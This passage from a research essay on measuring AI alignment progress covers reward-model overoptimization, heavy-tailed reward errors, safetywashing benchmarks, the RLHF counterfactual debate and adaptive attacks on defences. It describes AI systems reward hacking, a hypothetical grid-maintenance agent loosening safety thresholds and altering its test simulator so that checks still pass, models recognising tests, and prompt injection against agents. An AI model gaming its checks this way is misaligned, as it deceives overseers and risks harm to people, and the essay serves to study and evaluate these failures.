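The peak's location matters more when developers don't control the pressure, as when a capable system searches through plans on its own. At 16 nats, the old reward model's gains are gone, while the new one has lost little. A claim of progress on this criterion should state the peak's height and location, how steeply the reward falls beyond it, and the greatest pressure tested.

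### Why the curve turns down

David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant divided Goodhart's law into four effects, which Gao and colleagues used to interpret their curves. Regressional Goodhart is the mildest. If the proxy's score is the gold reward X plus independent noise Z, selecting for a high score partly selects for lucky noise. When both are normally distributed, each extra point of proxy score brings on average

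Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z))

points of gold reward. If the noise has a third of the variance of the gold reward, that is 0.75 points. The gain is disappointing but always positive, so this effect can't explain a fall.

Extremal Goodhart can, for example when a reward model learns from ordinary answers that longer ones are better, then applies that rule to answers so long that it no longer holds. Gao and colleagues think this effect is mainly responsible for β. Causal Goodhart arises when a feature goes along with quality but doesn't cause it. Informative answers tend to be long, but making an answer longer doesn't make it informative. In adversarial Goodhart, the system being optimized deliberately manipulates the measure. The researchers thought their models were too weak to do this and warned that their laws might break down once models could.

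If extremal Goodhart causes the fall in gold reward, a reward model with broader training should withstand more optimization, and the results mostly fit this. Larger reward models and more comparisons both helped, though below about 2,000 comparisons the reward models hardly beat chance. The size of the language model being optimized mattered less than one might expect. A 6-billion-parameter model gained less from optimization than one with 1.2 billion, but the gold reward peaked at almost the same KL for both. This comparison covers only two sizes, so it is only suggestive.

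Fresh feedback should help too. Suppose developers collect new comparisons and retrain the reward model in k rounds spread evenly over reinforcement learning. If α and β stay the same and the distances d add up across rounds, the curve becomes

R = d(α − β log d + β log k)

The peak gold reward is then k times as high and occurs k times as far out, so two rounds would double it. Gao and colleagues derived this formula but didn't test it, and they expected it to fail when k is large.

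Overoptimization also occurs in methods that have no separate reward model. Direct preference optimization (DPO) and similar methods train the language model directly on the comparisons. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, tested three such methods on summarization, with GPT-4 as the judge. Quality rose and then fell as KL grew, and models with looser KL limits often did best after seeing only a quarter of the data. The formula for reinforcement learning fitted these results, but a quadratic in d fitted them about as well.

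SimPO goes further and drops the comparison with the starting model. It works well when trained on a fixed set of preference comparisons. Çağatan and Akgün (2025), in *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, showed that SimPO corresponds to a kind of reinforcement learning that rewards varied output instead of penalizing KL. When they ran this training online against a reward model, it often overoptimized. At 2.8 billion parameters, no version of it beat the starting model, while training with a KL penalty stayed stable. They ran each setting only once, so some of the difference between model sizes may be due to chance.

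### How much more data buys

Gao and colleagues could not find a clean rule for how the curve depends on the amount of feedback. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias proposed one in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (September 2026).

They treat optimization as choosing from a large stock of possible answers whose gold rewards are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Any given prompt makes only a fraction p of these answers relevant. M is the number of comparisons in the training data, and K is the KL budget in nats. No method of using the data can then raise the average gold reward by more than

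σ √(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

The second term limits the gain because M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, of which about 2pM are relevant to the prompt. No method can do better than picking the best of those, and the best of many normal draws improves very slowly with their number. The first term reproduces the √KL rise that Gao and colleagues saw. The smaller term limits the gain, so developers should let K grow roughly in line with log(pM).

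Nobody has measured p for a real system, so this example assumes a value of 0.001. With 300,000 comparisons, 2pM is 600, the data ceiling is 3.58σ, and the useful KL budget is 6.4 nats. With 3 million comparisons, the ceiling is 4.17σ and the budget is 8.7 nats. Ten times the data therefore raises the ceiling by about 17 percent.

Because p and M appear only as a product, a technique that made each labelled answer relevant to ten times as many prompts would raise the ceiling as much as collecting ten times as many labelled answers. For a team that already has hundreds of thousands of comparisons, improving generalization may cost less than collecting more labels.

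To test the rule, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on up to 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy, they raised n as far as 8,192 and recorded the highest gold reward. A curve of the form a + b√(log M) explained 97 to 99 percent of the variation when the labels were clean, and about 95 to 96 percent when about a third of them were reversed. For the smallest proxy with clean labels, a straight line in M explained only 57 percent, and a straight line in √M explained 80 percent.

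This is strong evidence that returns to data diminish steeply, but weaker evidence that gains follow the square root of log M. For that proxy, a curve in plain log M explained 99.0 percent, against 99.2 for the square-root curve, and it did slightly better than the square-root curve when the labels were noisy. The two curves have nearly the same shape over this range. If we extend both to 3 million comparisons, the square-root curve adds 30 percent of the gain made between 600 and 300,000, and the plain logarithm adds 37 percent.

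The theory assumes that gold rewards are normally distributed, but they were skewed for all four prompts the researchers examined in detail. The researchers also did not use human labels or train a language model against the proxies. The formula gives an upper bound, so it levels off where real curves turn down. Developers can use it to estimate the most that feedback could achieve, but not how badly a particular reward model fails once they optimize past that point.

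### What a nat does not tell

The same KL divergence from the initial policy does not represent the same amount of optimization under reinforcement learning as under best-of-n. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning used far more KL both to reach peak performance and to decline from it. If performance with one reward model peaks at 9 nats under best-of-n and 40 nats under reinforcement learning, the reward model is no more robust in the second case.

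KL counts every change in the output, whether or not it matters. Suppose a model chooses at random between "while" and "whereas" twenty times in a long answer, and training makes it always write "while". Each choice adds log 2 to the divergence, for a total of 13.9 nats, which is more than the 12.8 nats from best-of-1,000,000 sampling. By contrast, a model that sabotages its user's work in one answer in a million could start doing so in one answer in a hundred with a divergence of only about 0.08 nats.

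In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the two methods looked more alike in plots of gold reward against the proxy's score, though reinforcement learning had a somewhat higher peak. Different reward models may use different scales, so this comparison works best for optimizers on the same reward model. Nats are still a good unit for comparing two reward models under one optimizer, if the starting model and prompts are the same.

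The gold reward is the other weak point, because the gold model is itself a proxy. In the riddle about holes and water, the best of 30,000 answers described a pothole, and the gold model scored it above "A sponge". Gao and colleagues acknowledged that their curves don't account for any gap between the gold model's labels and what people want. The true peak could therefore come earlier than the measured one, especially if the gold model and the proxy make the same mistake.

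Automatic checks of mathematics or code avoid some of this, but they are proxies too. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) points out that a checker that tests only the final answer gives the same score to a sound derivation and to a correct guess with invented reasoning. Such a checker may be good enough if the developer only needs the answer, but it can't show whether the model reasons honestly.

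### Rare but enormous errors

Developers often limit KL divergence, hoping to stay where the reward model is reliable. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that this can fail completely when the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of very large errors falls more slowly than exponentially with their size.

If a reward model's error exceeds t with probability 1/t³, it overrates one answer in 10¹⁸ by more than a million. A model could produce such answers once in 100,000 times and otherwise behave exactly as before. Its average score would rise by at least 10 although its answers would be no better, and its KL divergence from the original model would be only about 0.0003 nats. If the errors were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, raising the average score by 10 through errors alone would require a KL divergence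 of at least 50 nats. With heavy-tailed errors, a model can reach any average score with a KL divergence arbitrarily close to zero, so no KL limit is small enough to be safe.

The theorem proves that such models exist but leaves open whether training finds them. Kwa and colleagues also tested two open reward models for heavy tails, and the scores seemed mostly light-tailed. When they searched for inputs with unusually high scores, a model that used the best of them 1 percent of the time would have gained 0.026 points of reward with 13 nats of KL divergence.

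The light tails make it harder to explain why Gao and colleagues saw true quality fall. Kwa and colleagues proved that if errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, and quality has no upper limit, then relaxing the KL penalty makes quality grow without limit. Quality probably fell because the errors depend on it. Suppose quality follows a standard normal distribution, and the reward model is exactly right about very good and very bad answers but makes large errors about mediocre ones. An extremely high score is then much more likely to belong to a mediocre answer that the model overrated than to an extraordinary one, so selecting for higher scores eventually brings average quality back to where it started.

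Another way to guard against heavy tails is to change the measure of distance. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, replace KL with the Rényi divergence, which gives more weight to answers whose probability has risen by a huge factor. Its order-2 version is

D₂(P‖Q) = log Σ P(x)² / Q(x)

For the model that exploits one-in-10¹⁸ answers, this comes to about 18 nats instead of 0.0003. Zhang and colleagues proved that, for a broad family of heavy-tailed rewards, limiting Rényi divergence also limits how far the score can inflate. They also showed that best-of-n avoids the worst of the problem, because it can't multiply any answer's probability by more than n. Best-of-1,000 would produce the one-in-10¹⁸ answers at most once in 10¹⁵ times. In their experiments, penalizing Rényi divergence kept the proxy's score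 better in line with the gold reward than penalizing KL did. They made the rewards heavy-tailed artificially in some of these experiments, because ordinary reward models often look light-tailed. In others, the heavy tails came from weaknesses in the reward model.

Gui and colleagues tested real reward models and judged answers by whether they passed automatic checks, which is a better gold standard than another reward model. In 59 of 65 pairings of a task with a reward model, the top-scoring eighth of answers was at least as good as the average answer. The six exceptions were all in code generation. One reward model there gave its best results at n = 2, when selecting from two programs. With three others, including one with 340 billion parameters, choosing the highest-scoring of several programs was worse than taking one at random.

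They also tried limiting n as a remedy, choosing the limit on half the data and testing it on the other half. For the six bad pairings, this raised the share of correct programs by about 9 percentage points compared with best-of-32. The reward model's ordinary ranking accuracy predicted where a limit would help almost as well as their specialized measure did, so a developer who can't study the extreme scores can still use ranking accuracy as a warning sign.

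These tests sampled only 32 answers per prompt, or about 2.5 nats of optimization. A flaw confined to the top ten-thousandth of scores could change the average result by at most 0.3 percent of the full range with 32 answers, but by as much as 63 percent with 10,000. Gui and colleagues therefore warn against extending a rising curve beyond the number of answers sampled. Gao and colleagues' successful prediction shows that extrapolation can work, but a smooth fit can't rule out a flaw that appears only with more answers.

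### Very large outcome spaces

The experiments so far concern answers to prompts. An AI agent that acts in the world has far more possible outcomes to choose from, some of them disastrous. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) imagine a coding agent that maintains the software for an energy grid. Its reward depends on having few outages and passing simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the thresholds that trigger them, then alters the simulator so that the tests still pass. These changes increase both its reward and the risk of a catastrophic blackout.

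Developers could forbid that particular trick, but Marklund and colleagues argue that there are too many others to list. They prove a lower limit on how much information about people's preferences a fixed reward function must contain if a very capable agent is to maximize it safely:

bits required ≥ D / a

Here a is the greatest chance that any particular outcome is attainable, averaged over the environments the agent might face. D grows with the gap between safe performance and what the agent would achieve by maximizing an arbitrary reward function. Dividing by a reflects the need for contingency plans, since the reward function has to identify many safe outcomes if most of them turn out to be unattainable.

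How alarming this is depends on numbers nobody has measured. Rewards in the theorem run from −1 to 1. If safety requires an average of 0.5, and the figure for an arbitrary reward function is 0.01, then D is about 2.3 bits. If a is one in a million, the reward function needs at least 2.3 million bits, less than the size of a typical photograph. If a is one in a trillion, it needs about 290 gigabytes. Marklund and colleagues suggest that a coding agent might need millions or billions of outcomes, each taking terabytes to describe, which would be infeasible.

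The theorem also assumes that learning the value of one outcome reveals nothing about any other. But real reward models generalize, which is why people train them. The researchers extend the result to groups of similar outcomes with the same value, and argue that the requirement stays just as large. Their argument assumes that the outcomes in each group are either all attainable or all unattainable. If a typical group contained at least one attainable outcome, a would be close to 1 and the requirement would be far smaller.

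They also prove a more hopeful result, called Goldilocks' Law. Under mild conditions, however few bits developers can supply, some reward function and some level of optimization pressure give a better outcome than not optimizing at all. So as optimization increases, the outcome can still improve before it worsens, even where unlimited optimization would be catastrophic. But the proof doesn't locate the peak, and for an agent running an energy grid, developers can't safely find it by increasing the pressure until something goes wrong.

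## Separating safety gains from gains in general capability

Suppose a developer adds a new kind of honesty training to its next model, which scores 72 on a truthfulness test on which the previous model scored 60. The new model is also larger and learned from more text. If larger models do better on this test even without honesty training, the extra 12 points don't show that the honesty training worked. A commenter in the RLHF exchange made a similar complaint that, under a loose enough definition, every gain in capability counts as solving an alignment problem.

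*Safetywashing*, by Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), measured how common this confound is. The title is their word for passing off capability gains as safety gains.

### One number for capability

Ren and colleagues tested 26 chat models, ranging from half a billion to well over 100 billion parameters. They separately tested 27 base models, which were trained only to continue text. They ran every model on twelve tests of knowledge and reasoning, such as school mathematics problems and medical exam questions.

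The researchers put the results in a table, B, with a row for each model and a column for each test, and rescaled every column to have mean 0 and variance 1. They then used principal component analysis, which finds the weights (PC₁) that make the weighted sum of the twelve results vary as much as possible between models. That sum is the capability score of model i:

capability scoreᵢ = (B · PC₁)ᵢ

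With only two tests whose scores tend to rise together, each test has a weight of about 0.707. A model 1 standard deviation above average on the first test and 0.6 above on the second would score 0.707 × (1 + 0.6), or about 1.13.

A single number can replace twelve test scores only if the tests mostly agree. That number captured 70.8 percent of the variance for the chat models and 78.3 percent for the base models. The chat-model figure is about what one would expect from the average correlation between pairs of tests, which was 0.675. If every pair correlated at exactly that level, the single number would capture (1 + 11 × 0.675)/12, or 70 percent, of the variance.

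The last step compares capability with safety. The researchers flipped safety scores where necessary so that higher always meant safer, ranked the models on both measures, and calculated Spearman's correlation. Without ties it is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where d is the gap between a model's two ranks and n is the number of models. It is 1 if the two orders match and −1 if one reverses the other. The capability scores below are real, and the two safety tests are invented.

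| Model | Capability score | Safety test X | Safety test Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 70B Instruct | 4.58 | 71 | 60 |
| Llama-3 8B Instruct | 1.10 | 64 | 75 |
| Llama-2 7B Chat | −1.86 | 66 | 82 |
| Gemma-1.1 2B Instruct | −4.07 | 50 | 55 |
| Qwen-1.5 0.5B Chat | −7.56 | 41 | 70 |

On test X, only the second and third models swap places, so the squared rank gaps sum to 2 and ρ is 1 − 12/120 = 0.9. On test Y, the rank gaps are 3, 0, 2, 1 and 2, so their squares sum to 18 and ρ is 0.1. A developer could expect to raise its score on test X just by training a more capable model.

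The rank correlation ρ ignores the size of a gain. If each more capable model beat the last by a tenth of a point, ρ would be 1, but the improvement would be too small to advertise. Ren and colleagues therefore thought that a benchmark is most open to abuse when its scores are highly correlated with capability and also rise steeply with it.

### Which safety scores rise with capability

For comparison, they cite a correlation of 0.815 between the mathematics sections of the SAT and the ACT, two American college entrance exams that measure much the same thing. They counted anything below 0.40 as low. Around half of the safety benchmarks turned out to correlate highly with capability. These are some of the results for chat models:

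| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Answers questions about long passages | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | Recognizes everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers an AI judge rates highly | 0.79 |
| GPQA | Answers graduate-level science questions | 0.78 |
| Chatbot Arena | Gives answers the public prefers | 0.62 |
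| Discrim-Eval | Treats groups alike in decisions such as loans | 0.33 |
| HarmBench, human-written jailbreaks | Refuses harmful requests despite a trick prompt | −0.31 |
| MACHIAVELLI, power | Avoids seeking power in text games | −0.46 |
| Sycophancy | Doesn't repeat the user's opinion back | −0.67 |
| WMDP | Lacks knowledge useful for making weapons | −0.89 |

MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena measure roughly what RLHF trains for, so a high score on either is weak evidence of safety. Sycophancy got worse as models became more capable. No one could have told from the benchmarks' names which ones track capability. ANLI, a set of language problems chosen because they fooled earlier models, sounds like a test of resistance to attack, as the jailbreak tests do, but its correlation with capability was 0.82.

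The formula can matter as much as the subject. Calibration means that a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right, and one common measure, the Brier score, adds two things together. For a model that always states confidence c and is right a fraction a of the time, they are

(a − c)² + a(1 − a)

Only the first term of the Brier score, the squared gap between confidence and accuracy, measures calibration. A model that is right 60 percent of the time and reports 60 percent confidence scores 0 + 0.24 = 0.24. One that is right 95 percent of the time but reports 85 percent confidence scores 0.01 + 0.0475, or about 0.06. Lower scores are better, so the worse-calibrated model does much better because it is more accurate. Across chat models, better Brier scores correlated with accuracy at 0.955. The square root of the first term alone, averaged over confidence levels, correlated with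 accuracy at 0.20.

Ren and colleagues thought that safety benchmarks whose scores correlate negatively with general capability were not prone to safetywashing. But on those benchmarks, a loss of capability can be mistaken for a safety gain. The easiest way for a model to do well on WMDP is to know very little, so a technique that damaged its general knowledge would raise its score. A developer who claims to have removed dangerous knowledge should also show that the model can still do ordinary biology.

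The smaller correlations are uncertain. If a benchmark had no relation to capability, a sample of 26 independent models would still give a correlation beyond ±0.39 about one time in twenty. These models weren't independent, since eight came from the Qwen family. The sample is enough to show that TruthfulQA scores rise with capability, but not that resistance to jailbreaks falls as capability rises.

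### Later results, and tests that scale does not solve

The models in that study are old and weak by current standards, and later work has mostly looked at AI agents, which act through software tools. *PropensityBench* (2025) measures how readily agents turn to dangerous actions in areas such as cybersecurity. Models' safety scores on it had a correlation of only about 0.10 with their Chatbot Arena ratings. Those ratings are a rough measure of capability, which may have made the link between safety and capability look weaker than it is.

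*Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) shows how much the correlation between capability and safety scores depends on the choice of models. Capability and scores on misalignment tests correlated at −0.45 among its first 21 models, 0.07 among 19 newer ones, and −0.16 across all 40. After adjustment for capability, the developer's identity accounted for roughly a third of the remaining variation in misalignment ranks and over half of that in jailbreak ranks. Developers' choices therefore seem to matter a good deal, but developers differ in too many ways for anyone to credit a particular technique.

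Researchers would also like tests with flat or inverse scaling, on which larger models do no better than small ones, or do worse. In *Benchmark Design and Evaluation*, part of its research agenda, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, calls for sets of problems that show such scaling and are realistic stand-ins for future alignment problems, such as those that might arise when AI systems do AI research. It also asks for a test of reward models that judge research advice, with evidence that scores don't simply follow broader progress from more computing power and from training on checkable answers. UK AISI listed both as questions on which it knew of no earlier work.

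Ren and colleagues found that general capability correlated at 0.58 with scores on a test of following simple instructions, such as a word limit, but at only 0.16 with scores on a test in which users try to talk the model out of its rules. A low correlation may not last. The researchers suspected that ANLI once measured something separate from general capability but stopped doing so as models improved, so tests need to be rechecked with each generation of models. A low correlation also doesn't show that a test is good, since a test that gave random scores would have one too.

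### Crediting the technique rather than the model

The obvious remedy is to compare the same model with and without the technique. Good experiments on debate do this. Some of them used QuALITY, which Ren and colleagues classed as a capability benchmark, but they measured how much debate helped a given judge who couldn't see the passage. When two methods use the same debater, a bigger debater's better reading doesn't explain a difference between them. Ren and colleagues are too quick to conclude from the correlation that many scalable-oversight methods are repackaged capability work.

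Ren and colleagues worry that people ignore such rules once a benchmark becomes popular. BBQ, a test of social bias, includes unambiguous questions only for contrast with the ambiguous ones. Scores on the unambiguous questions correlate with capability at 0.77, but Google DeepMind still reported them as a safety measure for its Gemma models. Ren and colleagues therefore prefer benchmarks whose design removes the effect of capability.

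When two released models differ in many ways besides the honesty training, a judge can at least subtract the gain that the capability trend predicts. Suppose models without the training score on average 57 + 3 × capability, and the developer's old and new models have capability scores of 1 and 4. The trend predicts scores of 60 and 69, a gain of 9 points. The new model scored 72, which is 12 points more than the old one, so at most 3 of those points can be attributed to the training.

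Holding model size fixed doesn't show whether a technique improved safety or general capability. At equal size, raters preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3, so RLHF certainly did something that scale had not. They might have preferred it because it was more honest or because it was more useful, and a preference score can't separate the two.

### Whether a correlated property still counts

A property can improve with general capability and still be a safety property. If a more knowledgeable model gives fewer patients dangerous advice, patients are safer, even if no safety team worked on the improvement.

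Ren and colleagues can accept this, because their argument is about where safety researchers should put their effort. If more capable models will be more truthful anyway, working on truthfulness adds little, and researchers should choose problems that will persist or get worse. They also deny that overall risk must fall as models improve, since the same progress that reduces errors makes models more useful to someone building a weapon.

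This advice is sensible when a benchmark measures the property of interest, but it could be harmful when the benchmark doesn't. For example, TruthfulQA tests whether a model knows that common myths are false, and a model could know this and still lie about its own plans. Yudkowsky's argument about the reward button also predicts that approval will rise with capability until the AI can outwit its overseers. A high correlation among models that people can still supervise is therefore consistent with both that prediction and the hope that the problem will solve itself. So the data don't fully support the conclusion that alignment theory is "counterproductive" as a guide to research. The correlations show that popular benchmarks fail to isolate what the theorists worry about, and the theorists could still be right to worry.

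The trend between capability and safety can also result from earlier safety work. Among base models, the correlation between capability and resistance to human-written jailbreaks was −0.79, so more capable models tended to be less resistant. Among chat models it was only −0.31, most likely because they had been trained to refuse harmful requests. It would therefore be a mistake to conclude from the improved trend that this training was unnecessary. Ren and colleagues suggest judging a technique partly by whether it makes safety improve as models scale, or at least stop getting worse.

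### Whether RLHF would have come anyway

A technique can have a real effect and still deserve little credit if others would have produced it soon afterwards. It may also have sped up developments its inventors didn't want. Christiano considered both possibilities for RLHF in an essay defending his 2017–2020 work on it.

In Christiano's account, most machine-learning researchers before 2017 thought that training on expensive human judgements was impractical, so they had no interest in its deeper problems. A working version of RLHF would make those problems visible and let people start on methods such as debate. He never doubted that somebody would develop RLHF eventually, and he saw the benefit as having it earlier, before it mattered commercially.

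He thought the harm was small. His self-described wild guess was that his work on RLHF and early language models sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent over that period and brought powerful AI forward by a few days. The two figures agree, since 0.3 percent of four years is about four days. He also argued that holding RLHF back would have created an overhang of unused potential. People would have underestimated AI for longer and then caught up abruptly, with less time to react.

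The critic who estimated that ChatGPT led to $10 billion of extra investment denied that RLHF was bound to arrive so soon. The critic said that Anthropic, founded by former OpenAI staff, was the only other capabilities-focused lab to build an RLHF system between GPT-3 and ChatGPT.

The two disagreed less about the $10 billion figure once they compared definitions. The critic was counting all spending on AI, perhaps $200 billion to $500 billion a year, so $10 billion was an increase of 2 to 5 percent. Christiano said he could probably accept that. He guessed that if OpenAI hadn't released ChatGPT, artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what people can) would arrive one to four weeks later. The critic estimated 8 to 16 weeks, because the new money was aimed more directly at such systems and there was some chance of a much larger effect on competition.

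They still disagreed about how much of ChatGPT's effect was due to RLHF. The critic said at least half. Christiano thought supervised training on good dialogues would have done nearly as well, which might put RLHF's share at a tenth. If ChatGPT brought general AI forward by 2 weeks and a tenth of that was due to RLHF, then RLHF brought it forward by about a day and a half. If ChatGPT's effect was 12 weeks and RLHF's share was half, the figure is six weeks. The second estimate is 30 times the first, and the disagreements over ChatGPT's effect and RLHF's share contribute about equally to the gap.

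*What just happened?*, an essay by a former DeepMind and OpenAI researcher, agrees with the critic and adds that several teams can together make a technique arrive much sooner, even when each can truthfully say that it made almost no difference. Safety-minded researchers led or promoted the early work on RLHF at OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic, and many justified it by saying that someone else would otherwise do it. Suppose three such teams would finish after 24, 25 and 26 months, and nobody else would until month 48. If only the first team stops, RLHF arrives one month later, and if only one of the others stops, nothing changes. If all three stop, it arrives two years later.

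The same essay criticizes the argument from overhangs. People used this argument to defend faster progress on whichever input they were working on, assuming that something else would limit progress later. When people make the argument about algorithms, investment and public awareness alike, few inputs are left that could limit progress. This is a fair objection to using the argument as a general excuse, but it doesn't show that any particular overhang was imaginary.

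RLHF may not be the largest contribution of safety work to AI capabilities. According to *What just happened?*, the wish to run safety experiments on stronger models was part of the case for scaling up GPT-2 and GPT-3, and ChatGPT reused much of WebGPT's code. The piece expresses uncertainty about whether the acceleration was bad for the world, and objects mainly to the reasoning people used to excuse it.

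### Evidence that would settle the dispute

Both sides have cited evidence about how much of the effect came from RLHF, but none of it isolates RLHF's contribution. In 2022, OpenAI released two versions of GPT-3.5, one trained to imitate highly rated answers and a later one trained with RLHF. Christiano had seen comparisons that showed a real but modest difference between them. But the two versions may have differed in other ways, and the first had also learned from human ratings, so both used RLHF under a broad definition.

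The critics point to Sydney, Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which apparently lacked RLHF and behaved erratically in public in early 2023. Christiano replied that Microsoft had trained it badly even by the standards of supervised training. *What just happened?* also cites raters' preference for a small InstructGPT model over a far larger GPT-3. But it wrongly describes the larger model as supervised-trained, so the result doesn't show what RLHF adds to supervised training.

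A direct experiment would be fairly cheap now. Researchers could train three versions of one base model, using the same amount of human labour on each: one with RLHF, one on good example dialogues, and one to imitate its own best-rated answers. Members of the public would use all three without knowing which was which, and other testers would try to provoke the behaviour that embarrassed Microsoft. If the other two versions did about as well as the RLHF version on both tests, Christiano's estimate of RLHF's share would look right.

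Learning how soon others would have built RLHF would require dated plans from laboratories where no safety researchers were pushing for it. Google's and Microsoft's budgets from just before and after ChatGPT's release would show how much spending the release prompted. Companies keep most of these records private, which is one reason the argument has lasted.

If RLHF was coming anyway, its safety benefits, like its costs, come only from its arriving early, and they depend on whether researchers used the extra years. Christiano conceded that he had expected debate and similar methods to give interesting results on models about a hundred times smaller than they needed. He called this the best argument that the early work had little impact, because people could have waited for larger models. The first evidence that debate training reduces reward hacking came in 2026, nine years after the first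 deep-learning experiments with RLHF. If a team that took up RLHF in 2021 for purely commercial reasons would have made that result possible just as soon, the head start contributed nothing to it.

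## Checking that a measured improvement is real

Suppose a developer compares the same model with and without a safety technique, so general capability can't explain the difference, and the failure rate drops from 10 percent to 2 percent. The model may be no safer even if both figures are accurate. The testers may not have tried hard enough to make it fail, or the failures may now occur where nobody was counting them. The model may have recognized the test and behaved better because of it. Or the test may measure something other than what its name suggests.

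### Defences that nobody had attacked properly

An image classifier can mistake a cat for a lorry after changes that no person would notice. Researchers call these altered images adversarial examples, and have proposed defences against them for more than a decade. They usually score a defence by the classifier's accuracy on altered images, with a limit on how much the attacker may alter them.

Most attacks on image classifiers follow the gradient, which shows how to change each pixel slightly to increase the classifier's error. The attacker makes the change, recalculates the gradient and repeats. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences accepted at a leading machine-learning conference, all of which were supposed to withstand an attacker who knew the classifier completely. Seven of them worked by making the gradient useless,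 for example by adding random steps or steps that have no gradient. Pictures that fooled the classifier still existed, but the usual search couldn't find them. Athalye and colleagues estimated the gradient by other means and defeated six of the seven completely and the seventh partly.

One of the seven, PixelDefend, cleaned up each picture before classifying it. Its developers reported 46 percent accuracy under attack on a standard set of small photographs, but the new attack reduced this to 9 percent. Adversarial training, which trains the classifier on altered pictures, kept 47 percent accuracy on the same photographs with the same limit on how much each picture could be changed. The two defences would have seemed about equally good to a reader comparing their published figures.

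Athalye and colleagues also listed signs that an attack is too weak to test a defence. An attacker who may change a picture without limit can replace it with a different picture, so the attack should always succeed. If it doesn't, the attack is broken, and its failure under the normal limit is no evidence that the defence works. Another sign is that random changes fool the classifier where the gradient search found nothing.

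Researchers recommended testing defences against adversarial examples with adaptive attacks, which people design after the defence is finished and with full knowledge of how it works. Almost no defence papers reported such attacks in 2017, but nearly all did by 2020. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) then defeated all thirteen recent defences they tested. They needed no new tools, and their attacks were simpler than the ones the developers had tried. Many developers had reused an attack that had beaten someone else's defence, without adapting it to their own. Some had combined their defence with adversarial training and ended up with less protection than adversarial training gives alone. When Tramèr and colleagues contacted the developers, all but one group replied and agreed that the attacks worked.

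A judge learns little from the statement "we tested against adaptive attacks" without knowing what the attackers tried, what they learned from each failure, and how they fitted the attack to this defence. The judge also needs to know how the developer combined the results. Suppose one attack makes a classifier mislabel 50 of 100 pictures, and a second attack makes it mislabel the other 50. Accuracy is 50 percent against either attack alone, and a developer could report that figure. But an attacker who can try both will succeed on every picture, so the developer should report an accuracy of 0 percent.

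According to *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026), developers still propose defences that attackers soon break. Adversarial training remains effective, but it lowers accuracy on ordinary images, works poorly for large models and doesn't carry over to other kinds of attack.

Defences for language models have a similar weakness. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent will read, such as a web page. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compares fixed attacks with ones that adjust to the defence. Averaged over the defences for one small model, the best fixed attack succeeded 21.7 percent of the time and the best adaptive attack 41.8 percent. On a second model, the gap was 11.5 percentage points. The paper also proposes a new defence, so there was an incentive to make the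 existing ones look weak, but the history of image defences would lead us to expect a gap like this.

Not every safety technique needs to survive an attacker. For example, a fixed set of typical questions may be a fair test of a technique meant to reduce honest mistakes in medical answers. But training against a measure finds its errors, as an attacker would, so anyone who plans to train against one should test it as if it were under attack.

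### How cryptographers give credit

Cryptographers have long worked with hostile testers. Schneier points out in *Schneier's Law* that anyone can invent a cipher they can't break themselves, but inventing one that nobody else can break is hard. The only way to show that a cipher is this strong is to let the best cryptographers analyse it for years.

In *Why the Worst Cryptography is in the Systems that Pass Initial Analysis*, Schneier describes a client who insisted on designing his own cipher. Schneier's company broke the first version in a day and the repaired version in two days. They broke the third version too, but the fourth survived the 40 hours the contract paid for. The client was delighted, but Schneier thought he was in a way worse off than before, because he no longer knew what was wrong with his cipher.

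A little arithmetic supports Schneier. Suppose 90 percent of amateur ciphers have a serious flaw, and a week of analysis finds the flaw in 30 percent of the bad ones. After a cipher survives the week, the chance that it is flawed is

0.9 × 0.7 / (0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1) = 0.86

A clean test result is stronger evidence of safety when the testers were more likely to find a flaw if there was one. If a client's system has a 90 percent chance of containing a flaw, and analysts who would find 99 percent of flaws report none, the chance falls to about 8 percent. If the analysts were unlikely to find a flaw, the client learns almost nothing from the same report. Safety papers rarely estimate how likely the testers were to find a flaw. Researchers can do so by planting a known flaw in a model and seeing whether investigators find it, as they do in auditing games.

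Surviving attacks for years does not prove that a system is secure. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that each had discovered flaws in part of the cryptography that keeps the internet secure while testing unreleased models. The flaws are in the mathematics itself, so they were there all along. The companies still endorsed the field's standard that "systems earn trust by surviving repeated attempts to break them". That standard is good, but it supports trust only against the attackers who have tried so far, and that trust may need revising when a much better attacker arrives.

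Alignment can only partly copy the way cryptography tests ciphers, because a cipher stays the same while people attack it, but developers replace their models every few months and change the training each time. A safety technique can still build up a track record if outsiders attack each new version and developers publish the successful attacks as well as the failed ones.

### Failures that move out of sight

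A technique can reduce measured failures by moving them to where they aren't measured. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of problems such as reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score by a shortcut instead of doing the task. Google analysed an existing run in which training had acted directly on that reasoning, to estimate the effect.

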